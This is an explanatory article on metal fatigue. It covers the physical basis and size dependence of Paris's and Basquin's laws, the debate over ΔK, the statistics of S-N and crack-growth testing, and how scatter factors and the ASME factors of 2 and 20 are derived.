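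The other possibility is that Φ keeps changing as a power of the ratio, however small the ratio gets. Then

da/dN = (ΔK/σy)²·(ΔK/K_IC)^α·Φ₁(R, Z),

and collecting the powers of ΔK gives

m = 2 + α(R, Z) and C = Φ₁(R, Z)/(σy²·K_IC^α).

This is called incomplete similarity. The amount by which m exceeds 2, α(R, Z), may change with the stress ratio R and with Z, and so with the size of the specimen. Dimensional analysis does not give α, which has to come from tests or simulations. The formula for C does explain why its units change with m, since C contains K_IC raised to the power α.

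Both possibilities concern what happens as ΔK/K_IC becomes very small, but Ciavarella and colleagues point out that a real crack never reaches that limit, because it stops growing at the threshold. For a typical steel they use a threshold of 3 MPa√m and a toughness of 60 MPa√m, so the entire curve covers a factor of 20 in ΔK. Ritchie puts the power-law part between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶ metres per cycle in most ductile materials, which is three decades of growth rate but, with m = 3, only one decade of ΔK.

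In a shorter paper, *A generalized dimensional analysis approach to fatigue crack growth*, Ciavarella, Paggi and Carpinteri conclude that C and m would be true material properties only if dimensional analysis fixed the power. Most metals have exponents above 2, so engineers should not assume that constants measured on one specimen apply to a part of a different size.

### Does the exponent change with size?

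Suppose a steel has a yield strength of 600 MPa and a toughness of 60 MPa√m. For a sheet 2.5 mm thick, taking h as the thickness in metres,

Z = 600 × √0.0025 / 60 = 0.5.

For a plate 160 mm thick,

Z = 600 × √0.16 / 60 = 4.

Z² is the thickness of the metal divided by the size of the yielded zone at fracture, which is about (K_IC/σy)², or 10 mm for this steel. The sheet is much thinner than the yielded zone, and the plate is 16 times as thick as the zone. Barenblatt and Botvina suggested provisionally that the exponent m is constant up to a Z of about 1, rises linearly until about 2, and is constant again above that. If they were right, tests on the sheet would give a lower exponent than the one that applies to the plate.

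Ritchie says they had relied on a single series of results for one steel, and he checked the idea on a much larger set. He took published tests on steels with yield strengths from 433 to 2,035 MPa, all at room temperature and with the stress falling to nearly zero in each cycle, and plotted m against Z. The exponent rose with Z whether he used the specimen's width or thickness for h. The scatter was wide, and he attributed it to the variety of microstructures, specimen shapes and test frequencies.

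He explains this by a second kind of damage that adds to blunting. At small Z the metal at the tip yields freely, the crack advances by blunting alone, and m approaches 2. At large Z the surrounding metal prevents the tip from yielding sideways, which raises the stress there. Grains then split, grain boundaries separate, or small holes form and link up. Metals break in these same ways under a single heavy load. These processes contribute more as the highest K in the cycle approaches K_IC, so growth rises faster than ΔK². In the steels he examined, exponents above 3 occurred almost entirely where the toughness was below about 60 MPa√m.

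Ritchie's data are better evidence that m depends on brittleness than that it depends on size. Z is large for large specimens, but also for strong metals with low toughness, and the steels in his collection differed almost fivefold in strength. The rise in m with Z across many steels could therefore come mostly from differences between the steels. Isolating the effect of size requires specimens of different thickness cut from the same metal. The tests that Barenblatt and Botvina used did vary the thickness, but only for one steel, 4340.

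Ciavarella and colleagues extended the comparison to aluminium alloys, several groups of steels and two kinds of concrete. The exponent rose steeply with Z in aluminium, less steeply in most steels and hardly at all in low-carbon steel, and it fell in concrete. They found that the slope depended on the ratio of stiffness to strength, E/σy, and changed from positive to negative at a ratio of about 1,000. Size therefore seems to affect the exponent in some materials, but the rule that Barenblatt and Botvina proposed for metals does not hold for all of these materials.

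The exponent m also differs widely between classes of material. Ciavarella and colleagues give a range of 2 to 5 for metals and 10 to 50 for quasi-brittle materials such as concrete, which crack without much yielding. A 10% rise in ΔK makes a crack grow 33% faster when m is 3 and nearly seven times as fast when m is 20. The difference comes from the process at the crack tip, since cracks in concrete do not advance by blunting as they do in metals.

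### Why C and m go together

In metals, a high m usually comes with a low C. Ciavarella and colleagues cite a formula that Tanaka fitted to ductile steels in 1979, which amounts to

da/dN = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷·(ΔK/32.1)^m,

with growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m. Whatever the exponent, the line passes through the same point, at a ΔK of about 32. A steel with m = 3 has a C of 5.1 × 10⁻¹², and one with m = 4 has a C of 1.6 × 10⁻¹³, which is 32 times smaller.

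Some of this correlation comes from arithmetic. C is the growth rate that the fitted line gives at a ΔK of 1 MPa√m, far below the range of the data. If several lines pass through roughly the same cloud of points, the steepest gives the lowest growth rate at 1 MPa√m, and therefore the smallest C. The common point is still useful, because it shows where an error in the exponent has little effect. Cracks in the two steels grow at about the same rate at a ΔK of 32, but at a ΔK of 8 the crack in the steel with m = 4 grows a quarter as fast as the crack in the other. A laboratory that tested only near 32 could not tell the steels apart, although cracks spend most of their lives at much lower values.

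In concrete, C rises with m instead of falling. Ciavarella and colleagues warn of a "dangerous risk of extrapolation" when engineers treat C and m as constants and apply them beyond the range of sizes, loads and materials for which they were measured. They call power laws in fatigue "a guide, and no more than this".

### Deriving Basquin's law

Ciavarella and colleagues also show how something close to Basquin's law can come from crack growth. For very short cracks, some researchers have fitted the law

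da/dN = H·Δσ⁸·a,

where H is a constant. Adding up the cycles from a₀ to a_f, as for Paris's law, gives

N = ln(a_f/a₀)/(H·Δσ⁸).

The life falls as the eighth power of the stress, so Basquin's exponent is −1/8, or −0.125, near the −0.1 of a typical smooth specimen. The starting crack length matters much less than it does under Paris's law. Halving it from 10 to 5 micrometres adds 15% to the number of cycles the crack takes to reach 1 mm, whereas halving a 1 mm crack in the earlier worked example raised the life by about half. The derivation explains why the stress-life line for smooth specimens is so shallow, but the eighth power came from tests on short cracks.

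Statistical physicists approach the problem through disorder, the fact that some places in a material are weaker than others. *Universality behind Basquin's law of fatigue* (2008) belongs to this line of work, in which a common model is a bundle of parallel fibres that share a load. In a basic version, every cycle adds damage to each fibre in proportion to a power γ of the load p on it, so the damage per cycle is A·p^γ, where A is a constant. A fibre breaks when its damage reaches a limit, and the limits vary at random from fibre to fibre. Let F(c) be the fraction of fibres whose limit is below c. When the damage has reached c, that fraction has broken, and each surviving fibre carries σ/(1 − F(c)), where σ is the load per original fibre. The damage then grows at the rate

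dc/dN = A·σ^γ/(1 − F(c))^γ.

Separating the variables and integrating until the last fibre breaks gives

N = [1/(A·σ^γ)]·∫(1 − F(c))^γ dc.

The integral does not contain the load, so N is proportional to σ^−γ. This is Basquin's law with b = −1/γ, so b = −0.1 requires γ = 10.

The disorder affects only the constant in front. If γ is 10 and the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is 1/11. If every fibre had a limit of 0.5, the integral would be 1/2, so the disordered bundle lasts only 18% as long as a uniform one with the same average limit. The two bundles' lines are parallel on logarithmic axes. The exponent also does not depend on the fibres sharing the load equally. If the neighbours of a broken fibre took most of its load, as the metal beside a crack does, doubling the total load would still double the load on every fibre at each stage.

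The derivation depends on the assumption that damage per cycle follows a power law in the load. The derivation explains why a power law for small pieces of a material becomes a power law with the same exponent for the whole, even when the pieces differ widely in strength. It does not explain why the small pieces follow a power law, or why γ is about 10 in steel. The model also gives reasons for the cut-offs at both ends of the line. If a fibre also breaks at once when its load exceeds a fixed strength, the line bends at high loads. If damage heals between cycles, a small enough load never breaks the bundle, so the material has a fatigue limit.

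Ciavarella and colleagues suggest that Paris's law may be more empirical than Basquin's, because Paris's exponent seems to change more with size. Engineers tend to hold the opposite view.

### The dispute over ΔK

Alderliesten, an aerospace engineer at Delft University of Technology, argues that engineers adopted similitude, the assumption behind Paris's law, without a proper physical justification. He calls the published growth equations "completely phenomenological", meaning that they describe the data without explaining them, and objects to the word "law". Van Kuijk writes in the Delft dissertation *Novel insights into the physics of fatigue crack growth* that ΔK has "no basis in physics".

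Their central complaint is that a load cycle has a top and a bottom, so it takes two numbers to describe, and ΔK is only one. Consider a crack under a stress that cycles between 0 and 100 MPa, and the same crack under a stress that cycles between 100 and 200 MPa. ΔK is the same in both cases, but the crack grows faster in the second. The usual explanation comes from Elber, who observed around 1970 that the faces of a crack touch before the load has fallen to zero. A closed crack cannot grow, so he counted only the part of the cycle in which it is open. He fitted this part as

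ΔKeff = (0.5 + 0.4R)·ΔK.

For the cycle from 0 to 100 MPa, R is 0 and half the range counts. For the cycle from 100 to 200 MPa, R is 0.5 and 70% of the range counts.

Alderliesten doubts that closure is the real cause of the stress ratio's effect. Layered composites and polymers show the same effect, although most of them yield too little for the usual kind of closure. Amsterdam and colleagues add that engineers apply the closure correction even at stress ratios where the crack never closes, and that all the versions of this correction are based on experiments rather than theory.

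Both groups of critics would replace the stress range with energy. The elastic energy in a part is proportional to the square of the stress. Loading from 0 to 100 MPa adds energy in proportion to 100², or 10,000, while loading from 100 to 200 MPa adds it in proportion to 200² − 100², or 30,000. The second cycle therefore puts three times as much work into the part. Amsterdam and colleagues tested 61 aluminium specimens at 13 stress ratios and found that energy alone was not enough, because at equal energy a higher maximum stress gave slower growth. They attribute this to the larger yielded zone that the crack has to push through. Their measure is therefore the cyclic energy term, ΔG, divided by the highest K in the cycle. Since ΔG is (Kmax² − Kmin²)/E, it simplifies to

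ΔG/Kmax = (1 + R)·ΔK/E.

The new measure is 1.5 times as large for the second cycle above as for the first, while Elber's fitted correction gives a ratio of 1.4. The energy argument therefore reproduces, without fitting, most of a correction that others found by experiment, and it also explains the division by E. It does not give the exponents, which Amsterdam and colleagues still fit to growth data. They also needed small further corrections to bring the data for all the stress ratios onto one line.

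In favour of ΔK, Ritchie points to "innumerable studies" over 40 years that verified the relation in metals, polymers, ceramics, rock and even bone. These studies are good evidence for using ΔK, but little evidence on whether ΔK or energy is the better measure. ΔG/Kmax equals ΔK multiplied by (1 + R)/E, which is constant for any one material at a fixed stress ratio, so the two measures would fit the same data equally well. Only tests at several stress ratios, or on materials of different stiffness, can distinguish them. Paris's original hypothesis is less open to the criticism than his law, because it concerned the whole history of K at the crack tip, and two cracks with the same history have the same maximum and minimum K. The doubtful step was reducing that history to ΔK alone.

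Alderliesten (2026), in *Adopting Principles from Physics to Fatigue Crack Growth*, accepts that the relations work well in design and expects engineers to keep using them. More ambitiously, he claims that physics could have produced the growth curves without large programmes of crack growth tests. Alderliesten and van Kuijk hypothesise that ordinary tests of strength and stretching provide enough information to predict crack growth under cyclic load. The method balances the work done on the part in each cycle against the energy that goes into new crack surface and yielding. Van Kuijk used it to predict growth curves for four tests, three on aluminium alloys and one on steel.

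Four tests are a small sample, and the method still depends partly on fatigue data. One of its constants, which acts like friction on a sliding box, comes from closure corrections that other researchers fitted to crack growth. The predictions also cover only cycles of constant size. Alderliesten says the treatment of stored elastic energy needs further work before the method can handle varying loads.

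### Why a power law, and where it stops

The best physical reason to expect a power law in crack growth comes from geometry and does not depend on the details of blunting. Ciavarella and colleagues trace the law to cracks that are much longer than the grains and much shorter than the part. In this range, an enlarged picture of a short crack looks like a picture of a long one. If no value of ΔK is special, then multiplying ΔK by some number should multiply the growth rate by a factor that depends only on that number. Power laws are the only smooth curves with this property. The argument holds for any exponent, so it can't be used to decide between 2 and 4.

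By the same reasoning, the power law should fail wherever some other length becomes comparable with the crack length or some other load becomes comparable with ΔK.

| Condition | Where it begins | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Very short crack | Near a length of (1/π)·(threshold ΔK/fatigue limit)² | Growth depends on crack length and on individual grains as well as ΔK |
| Very low ΔK | Near 0.7 nanometres of growth per cycle in the alloy that Amsterdam and colleagues tested | The curve steepens towards the threshold |
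| Very high ΔK | As the highest K in the cycle approaches K_IC | Brittle fracture adds to blunting |
| Widespread yielding | When the yielded zone is no longer small compared with the crack or the part | K no longer describes the stresses at the tip |

For a steel with a threshold of 3 MPa√m and a fatigue limit of 300 MPa (as a stress range), the critical length in the first row is about 0.03 mm. Engineers need fatigue tests to find both values, so this boundary is not predicted independently of fatigue data. For the upper boundary, a laboratory can measure K_IC by pulling a cracked specimen apart once, and the result indicates where the fatigue curve will turn upwards before anyone has run a fatigue test.

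No comparable shortcut exists for the slope of the line. Hertzberg's formula gives a fair first estimate for steels and aluminium alloys, but a designer who needs the growth rate of a particular alloy at a particular thickness and stress ratio has to measure it. An engineer planning to use the 160 mm plate has good physical reasons to distrust an exponent measured on the 2.5 mm sheet, but can get a better one only by testing thick plate.

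## How much test data stands behind a fatigue curve, and where does it run out?

Measuring the constants of a fatigue law is slow because each test destroys a specimen and may occupy a machine for days or weeks. Most fatigue curves are therefore based on few results.

### Drawing an S-N curve

In the 1970s, several research institutes evaluated the same fatigue results and drew noticeably different S-N curves. In 2012, a German committee began work on a procedure meant to eliminate such differences, which it published as the standard DIN 50100:2016.

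The specimens must match in material, heat treatment, shape and surface finish. In the standard, Basquin's law is N = C·L^−k, where L is the load amplitude and k = −1/b, so the generic steel with b = −0.1 has k = 10. The standard limits the law to the range from about 10,000 cycles to the knee point, a bend in the curve beyond which some specimens do not break.

DIN 50100 gives two ways of choosing the loads. In the pearl string method, each specimen can have its own load, which the engineer picks in the light of earlier results. In the load level method, the engineer uses only two loads, near the two ends of the sloping line. If the mean lives are 58,000 cycles at 600 MPa and 538,000 at 480 MPa, the slope is

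k = log(538,000/58,000)/log(600/480) ≈ 10.

Repeated tests at one load directly measure the scatter at that load. But with tests at only two loads, the engineer cannot tell whether one of them fell on the bend in the curve, which would distort the fitted slope.

In the pearl string method, the engineer fits the line by least squares and shifts every result parallel to it to a single load. The spread of the shifted results gives s, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of life. The committee's typical value for forged and machined steel is 0.10, so a life one standard deviation above the median is 26% longer than the median. According to *Effect of Stress Amplitude on Statistical Variability in Fatigue Life* (1953), most of the scatter in such tests comes from the metal, not from badly adjusted machines.

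The table shows how far the estimates are likely to be from the true values at 80% confidence if s is 0.10 and the lives range from 20,000 to a million cycles.

| Specimens | Error in mean life | Error in slope | Error in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −26% to +29% | −11% to +12% | −54% to +117% |
| 10 | −16% to +19% | −8% to +9% | −29% to +40% |
| 20 | −12% to +14% | −6% to +7% | −20% to +25% |
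| 100 | −6% to +6% | −3% to +3% | −9% to +10% |

Ten specimens locate the line fairly well but give little information about the scatter. For calculations about rare failures, the committee therefore recommends using a standard deviation averaged over many earlier test series on similar material.

### Specimens that do not break

At low loads, some specimens, called run-outs, are still unbroken when the test ends. The engineer sets the cut-off beforehand, usually at 5 million cycles for ferritic steels (which include most structural steels) and 10 million for aluminium and titanium. A run-out's life exceeds the cut-off by an unknown amount, so counting it as a failure at the cut-off would underestimate the metal's fatigue life. Discarding it would too, because only the specimens that broke would remain.

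DIN 50100 avoids both errors by estimating the load at which half the specimens reach the cut-off. The engineer tests one specimen at a time, moving down a step in load after each break and up a step after each run-out, so the results cluster around that load. Suppose there are 5 results at 280 MPa, 7 at 300 MPa and 3 at 321 MPa. The average result lies (0×5 + 1×7 + 2×3)/15 = 0.87 steps above the lowest load, and each step is about 7%, so the estimate is 280 × 1.07^0.87, or 297 MPa.

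Ten specimens are usually enough to estimate this load to within 5%, but the estimate of its scatter can be three times too large or too small. Even with 100 specimens, the scatter estimate is uncertain by about 30%.

### Computing a lower bound

A designer needs a life that most parts will reach, such as one that 95% of parts survive, with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that if many laboratories repeated the whole test programme, 95% of them would calculate a life low enough for at least 95% of parts to survive it.

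For tests at one load, the calculation is

log N_design = (mean of log N) − q·s,

where q depends on the number of specimens. If the laboratory knew the true mean and standard deviation, q would be 1.645, because 95% of a normal distribution lies above that point. If it knew only the standard deviation, it would have to allow for error in the mean, which shrinks with the square root of the number of specimens n, and q would be 1.645 + 1.645/√n. When it has to estimate both from the same specimens, q is larger again, and statistical tables give its value.

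The example below uses the generic steel at 500 MPa, with a mean life of 358,000 cycles and an s of 0.10.

| Specimens | q, scatter estimated from the tests | Design life (cycles) | Design life if the scatter is already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.14 | 110,000 | 203,000 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 183,000 | 217,000 |
| 20 | 2.40 | 206,000 | 225,000 |
| 100 | 1.93 | 230,000 | 236,000 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 245,000 | 245,000 |

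With only four specimens, the lower bound on life is less than a third of the mean life, even though the metal is no more variable than in a larger test. Most of this reduction comes from not knowing the scatter, so engineers value an estimate of it from earlier test series. The bound for a whole fitted line must also allow for error in the slope, so it moves further from the line towards both ends.

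All of these figures assume that log-life is normally distributed. A small test series covers only the middle of the distribution, roughly from the 10th to the 90th percentile. In that range a log-normal and a Weibull curve (another common choice for lifetimes) look almost the same, but they differ at low failure probabilities. The committee chose the log-normal because it usually fitted better in a large collection of test series.

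A laboratory can avoid assuming the shape of the distribution by testing more specimens. If it tests 59, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of specimens would outlast the shortest life it measured. This holds for any distribution, because the chance that all 59 outlast the life that 95% of specimens exceed is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. By the same argument, the turbine-disk criterion of one failure in a thousand requires 2,995 specimens. Nobody tests that many disks, so the limit depends on the assumed shape of the distribution as well as on the tests.

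### Sixty-eight identical crack tests

Fitting Paris's law takes fewer specimens because one growing crack gives many growth-rate measurements. But those measurements all come from the same piece of metal. To find out how much crack growth varies between specimens, Virkler, Hillberry and Goel repeated one test 68 times at Purdue University on 2.54 mm thick panels of the aircraft alloy 2024-T3 (*The Statistical Nature of Fatigue Crack Propagation*, 1978).

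Each panel had a crack in the middle, and the load cycled between 4.7 and 23.4 kN, 20 times a second. An observer followed the crack tip through a microscope at 150 times magnification and recorded the cycle count at 164 set crack half-lengths, from 9 mm to 49.8 mm. The team tested the panels in random order, kept the air dry and held the loads to within 0.2%. A load error of that size would change the life by less than 1%, so most of the variation in life came from the metal.

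The cracks took an average of 234,573 cycles to reach a half-length of 36.2 mm, with a standard deviation of 10,191 cycles, or 4.3% of the mean. Under the fitted distribution, about 95% of the cracks would reach 31 mm after between 196,000 and 253,000 cycles. Of the distributions the team ranked, a log-normal with a fixed minimum life fitted best at 137 of 163 crack lengths.

In almost every test the crack's growth rate suddenly rose or fell, sometimes again within a millimetre or two, as though the crack had entered weaker or tougher metal. Virkler and colleagues estimated that these patches ranged from under 1 mm to perhaps 10 mm across. Paris's law described the average of the tests well but individual cracks less well. Laboratories often smooth the readings before calculating da/dN, which can hide these changes in published growth curves. When the team recalculated crack lengths from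 the growth rates, a widely used seven-point smoothing method gave an average error of 6.8%, compared with 2.6% for a method that used only neighbouring readings.

They then tried to predict the spread of lives from the spread of growth rates. A computer drew a random growth rate for each short step of crack growth, independently of the last, and added up the cycles. The simulated mean life was within 1% of the measured one, but the standard deviation was only about 3,600 cycles, a third of the measured value. Fast and slow steps cancelled out in the simulation, whereas a real crack that was growing fast often kept growing fast for several millimetres. Assuming instead that a crack stays unusually fast or slow throughout gave a range of 140,000 to 328,000 cycles at 31 mm, more than three times as wide as the range from the tests.

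Ostergaard and Hillberry (1983) had more success by fitting a growth equation to each test separately, which gave every crack its own constants. The constants varied together along a nearly straight line, and this relation made it possible to predict the variation in crack growth accurately. An engineer who uses average values of C and m from a handbook loses the information about how the constants vary together.

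The 4.3% figure is also close to a best case, since one laboratory tested one lot of metal with unusual care. In two other series of constant-load tests on the same family of alloys, the standard deviations were about 18% and 9% of the mean life. In a series with varying loads it was 7%, so varying loads do not necessarily add scatter. According to *A study of stochastic fatigue crack growth modeling through experimental data*, many statistical models of crack growth may have been checked against only one data set, because such data take so long to collect.

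Crack growth also varies between production batches of the same alloy. Oldersma and Wanhill (1996), in *Variability of fatigue crack growth properties for 2024-T3 aluminium alloy*, compared growth data for 2024-T3 from reports published in 1958, 1959 and 1966. They were concerned that a designer who compares a new alloy with one batch of the old one may be measuring a difference between batches. Repeating Virkler's experiment with another thousand panels from the same lot would not reveal differences between batches.

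### Pooling data across alloys

Another approach is to combine results from many metals and look for what they share. Dimitriu and Bhadeshia (2010), in *Fatigue Crack Growth Rate Model for Metallic Alloys*, trained a set of neural networks on 12,807 crack growth rates from published tests on steels in air at room temperature. The inputs were ΔK, the stress ratio, the test frequency, the dimensions of the specimen and the starting crack, and three results of an ordinary tensile test (proof stress, tensile strength and elongation), so none of the inputs describing the metal came from a fatigue test.

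Only 158 of the 12,807 measurements lay more than three standard deviations from the predictions. The team split the data at random into halves for training and testing, however, and the result is less impressive because neighbouring points from a single crack could fall in both.

Applying the model to other metals was a harder test. Without any change, it reproduced the slopes of growth curves for three nickel alloys, a titanium alloy and an aluminium alloy, but slightly overestimated the growth rates. A colleague in industry then supplied the inputs for two unnamed materials and revealed the measurements only after the predictions were made. The two materials were the same titanium alloy with different heat treatments, and the predictions agreed well with the measurements.

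The model trained only on steels predicted slightly too fast crack growth in aluminium, which is surprising. Hertzberg's formula predicts that cracks grow more than 20 times as fast in aluminium as in steel because aluminium is less stiff. A model trained only on steels cannot learn that effect, so one would expect its predictions to be far too slow. The inputs listed for the aluminium are also inconsistent. They include a proof stress of 524 MPa and a tensile strength of 464 MPa, but tensile strength is the highest stress the metal reaches, so it cannot be the lower of the two. One comparison with doubtful inputs is weak support for extending the model to aluminium. The nickel and titanium results are stronger evidence that tensile properties account for much of the difference between alloys.

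### Beyond ten million cycles

The belief that steel has a fatigue limit came from curves that seemed to level off after a few million cycles. After the First World War, when aircraft parts and welded ships had made repeated stress a concern, Moore and Kommers began a large study of steels at the University of Illinois, with Basquin on the advisory committee. They planned to reduce the stress on each steel until specimens endured 100 million reversals (*An Investigation of the Fatigue of Metals*, 1921).

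At 20 cycles a second, a fatigue test takes 58 days to reach 100 million cycles and 19 months to reach a billion, so few laboratories could routinely run tests that long. Machines that vibrate a specimen about 20,000 times a second cut the time for a billion cycles to 14 hours, although such fast loading can heat the metal and leaves less time for the air to act on a crack.

Smooth steel specimens could still break in tests beyond ten million cycles. The cracks usually began at tiny non-metallic particles inside the metal rather than at the surface. Fatigue cracks could therefore start by two processes, and the flat part of the curve had shown only that the surface process was no longer causing failures within the time tested.

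The possible error in predicted life is large because the curve is shallow. Suppose the generic steel, whose knee is at 451 MPa and a million cycles, loses another 5% of its strength with each further tenfold increase in life. At 420 MPa it would last about 24 million cycles, but a designer who assumed a fatigue limit would expect it to last indefinitely. A shaft turning 50 times a second completes 24 million cycles in less than six days.

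Many ferritic steels show a nearly horizontal line as far as laboratories have tested them, so the old belief in a fatigue limit is not wrong for every steel or every service life. DIN 50100 replaced "fatigue limit" with "long-life fatigue strength" and recommended including the cut-off, such as 10 million cycles, in the symbol for the value. The standard forbids extrapolation beyond the cut-off. For aluminium, titanium and austenitic steel, it assumes the line continues to fall at a gentler slope.

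### Cracks too short for the long-crack data

Crack growth tests also have a lower limit on crack length, because the crack must be long enough to measure and to have grown away from the notch that started it. The thresholds in *Fatigue Crack Growth Data for Various Materials Deduced from the Fatigue Lives* (1972), for example, came from thin plates with cracks between 0.3 and 7.5 mm long.

Shorter cracks can grow below such thresholds, as S-N tests show. The steel from the discussion of the limits of Paris's law has a long-crack threshold of 3 MPa√m and a fatigue limit of 300 MPa as a stress range. In this steel, a crack 0.01 mm deep under a stress range of 400 MPa has a ΔK of about 2.2 MPa√m. According to the long-crack data, it should never grow, but smooth specimens break at that stress, so cracks of this size must be able to grow below the threshold. When researchers followed such cracks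 under the microscope, some grew quickly at ΔK values at which a long crack would not grow. Some then slowed or stopped at a grain boundary.

A designer who takes the threshold from long cracks can therefore allow a stress at which a tiny flaw grows. In response, laboratories in NATO countries jointly agreed on a common procedure for short-crack tests, tried it on the aluminium alloy 2024-T3, and put the results in a shared database. A supplementary programme covered other alloys.

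### From a specimen to a component

A standard specimen is small, polished and simply loaded. A real part has holes, fillets, welds and more stressed metal, and the extra metal leaves more places for a weak spot. If 95% of specimens survive a given load, a part with ten times as much equally stressed metal has a survival chance of about 0.95^10, or 60%, provided that weak spots are independent. Specimen size can also affect crack growth, for reasons that Barenblatt and Ritchie explored. Dimitriu and Bhadeshia found that specimen dimensions influenced growth rates in their steel data, although they should not in a valid test.

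Under DIN 50100, an engineer rejects a test result if a specimen cracks near the grips, because the grips may have caused the crack. In a test on a component such as a bolt, a crack beside the head counts even though it is close to where the machine holds the bolt, because bolts crack there in service. The load on the component must also resemble the load in use. Engineers therefore derive many S-N curves from tests on actual joints, including the curves for welds in Eurocode 3.

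Loads in service also vary, and Miner's sum ignores their order. *Fatigue Crack Propagation Under Program and Random Loads* (1967) describes experiments on 2024-T3 in which some load sequences held the maximum stress constant while the range changed, some did the reverse, and others mixed the loads at random or added isolated peaks. In earlier overload tests at Purdue, the experimenters measured a crack's steady growth only after it had passed the region affected by the overload. One large load can thus influence many later cycles, and constant-load tests can't show this. Aircraft manufacturers now also test specimens and whole airframes under loads that imitate a series of flights.

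### Testing each new material

There are enough fatigue data to show that a power law describes the middle of the growth curve in a great many metals, but not that it is the best law everywhere. At high maximum stress, Frost and Dugdale's rival law can describe long cracks better than Paris's. Paris's constants C and m hold only for the material and conditions tested.

Crack growth data need checking even for a familiar aircraft alloy. *Assessing Limited Pedigree da dN Crack Propagation Data* (Thomsen, 2021) compared growth rates for the aluminium alloy 7050-T7451, collected for the C-17 military transport, with values from several standard databases. Thomsen divided 1,388 pairs of ΔK and growth rate into 13 bands, each spanning a factor of two in growth rate, and fitted a distribution to each. His slides describe the factor of two as "folklore".

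Alderliesten's 2026 proposal to predict crack growth from ordinary strength tests would remove much of this work, and the neural network model gives it some support. 3D-printed metal would be a difficult test of the proposal. Melting the powder with a laser can leave pores and a rough surface, and the size and position of the pores depend on the machine, its settings and the printing direction. Small pores may barely change a tensile test result, which averages over the whole cross-section, but a fatigue crack can start from a single pore. A printed titanium bar and a forged one can therefore have similar tensile strengths but very different fatigue lives. Manufacturers test the printed metal separately, and they may have to repeat some tests when they change the printer or its settings.

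## What do scatter factors, safety margins and inspections add?

About half of all parts would fail before the life given by a fitted fatigue curve, so designers divide that life by a safety factor, lower the permitted stress, or have mechanics check parts in use for cracks. These precautions are older than the curves. Schütz cites a French book of 1853 that reported two rules for the axles of horse-drawn mail coaches. Some coaches had to get new axles after 60,000 km, while others had to have their axles inspected after 70,000 km and any cracks welded.

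### Deriving a scatter factor

Suppose that the base-10 logarithms of the lives of nominally identical parts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The mean life here is the life at the centre of that distribution, which half the parts outlast. A part that falls z standard deviations below the centre lasts only the mean life divided by 10^(z·s). To keep the chance of early failure below some limit, the designer looks up the matching z in a table of the normal distribution and divides the mean life by

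F = 10^(z·s).

For a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, z is 3.09. If s, the standard deviation of log10 life, is 0.2, the scatter factor F is 10^(3.09 × 0.2), or about 4.15. Operators would have to retire a part with a mean life of 400,000 cycles after about 96,000.

| Permitted chance of early failure | Factor if s = 0.1 | Factor if s = 0.2 | Factor if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
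| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 27 |

Because s is in the exponent, a modest underestimate of it greatly increases the share of parts that fail early. If a designer chooses a scatter factor of 4.2 assuming s is 0.2, but it is really 0.3, about 2% of parts will fail early, 20 times as many as intended.

The factor also depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. The engineer Elishakoff discusses safety factors that do not depend on the distribution's shape. For any distribution, the chance of falling z standard deviations below the mean is at most 1/(1 + z²). Guaranteeing a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 this way requires z = 31.6, which gives a factor of about 2 million when s = 0.2. That is far too large to build with. Engineers can use the everyday factor of 4 only because they believe they know roughly what the lower tail looks like.

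They also have to estimate the mean. A manufacturer may test hundreds of small specimens, but it usually tests only one complete airframe, which may happen to be better or worse than average. If the average comes from n tests, the gap between it and the log-life of a new part has a standard deviation of s·√(1 + 1/n), so the factor becomes

F = 10^(z·s·√(1 + 1/n)).

The stricter requirement is 95% confidence that at most 1 part in 1,000 fails early, which needs the same kind of lower bound as a design S-N curve. The table gives both factors for s = 0.2.

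| Number of tests | Factor for a 1-in-1,000 chance, allowing for error in the mean | Factor for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 4.2 | 4.2 |

An error in the estimated mean life affects every aircraft in the fleet, so in that way it is worse than ordinary scatter. About one test airframe in 44 will be at least two standard deviations better than average, which means lasting at least 2.5 times the mean life. If the manufacturer divides a test life of 2.5 times the mean by 4.2 to set the permitted life, about one aircraft in seven will fail before reaching it.

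The stress reduction needed to extend life by a given factor depends on the slope of the curve. To last 4.2 times as long, a smooth steel part with b = −0.1 needs a 13% reduction in stress, while a part that is cracked from the start, with m = 3, needs a 38% reduction.

### The pressure-vessel factors of 2 and 20

The Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives fatigue design curves for the steels in nuclear power plants. ASME fitted a mean curve to tests on small polished specimens in air and corrected it for mean stress. It then divided the stress by 2 or the life by 20, whichever gave the lower curve at each point.

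The factor of 20 on life sets the margin at short lives, and the factor of 2 on stress sets it at long lives. The two have the same effect where the curve's slope on logarithmic axes is about −0.23. The slope is steeper at short lives, where the metal yields in every cycle, and much flatter at long lives. With b = −0.1, a factor of 2 on stress is equivalent to a factor of about 1,000 on life, so the factor of 20 has no effect.

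Chopra and Shack (2007) reviewed both factors for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, in *Effect of LWR Coolant Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials*. The Code's factor of 20 was the product of three allowances. Chopra and Shack replaced each one with a range and added a fourth allowance.

| Effect | Original allowance | Range in the 2007 review |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between batches of steel, and test scatter | 2.0 | 2.1–2.8 |
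| Size of the part | 2.5 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Surface finish and similar effects | 4.0 | 2.0–3.5 |
| Order of the loads | none | 1.2–2.0 |
| Product | 20 | 6.0–27.4 |

The upper product of 27.4 would apply to a part made from a poor batch of steel, with the roughest surface, the largest size effect and the worst order of loads. Few parts combine all four, so Chopra and Shack simulated many parts with randomly drawn effects and looked for the factor that would cover 95% of them. It was between 11.0 and 12.7, depending on the steel, and they proposed 12.

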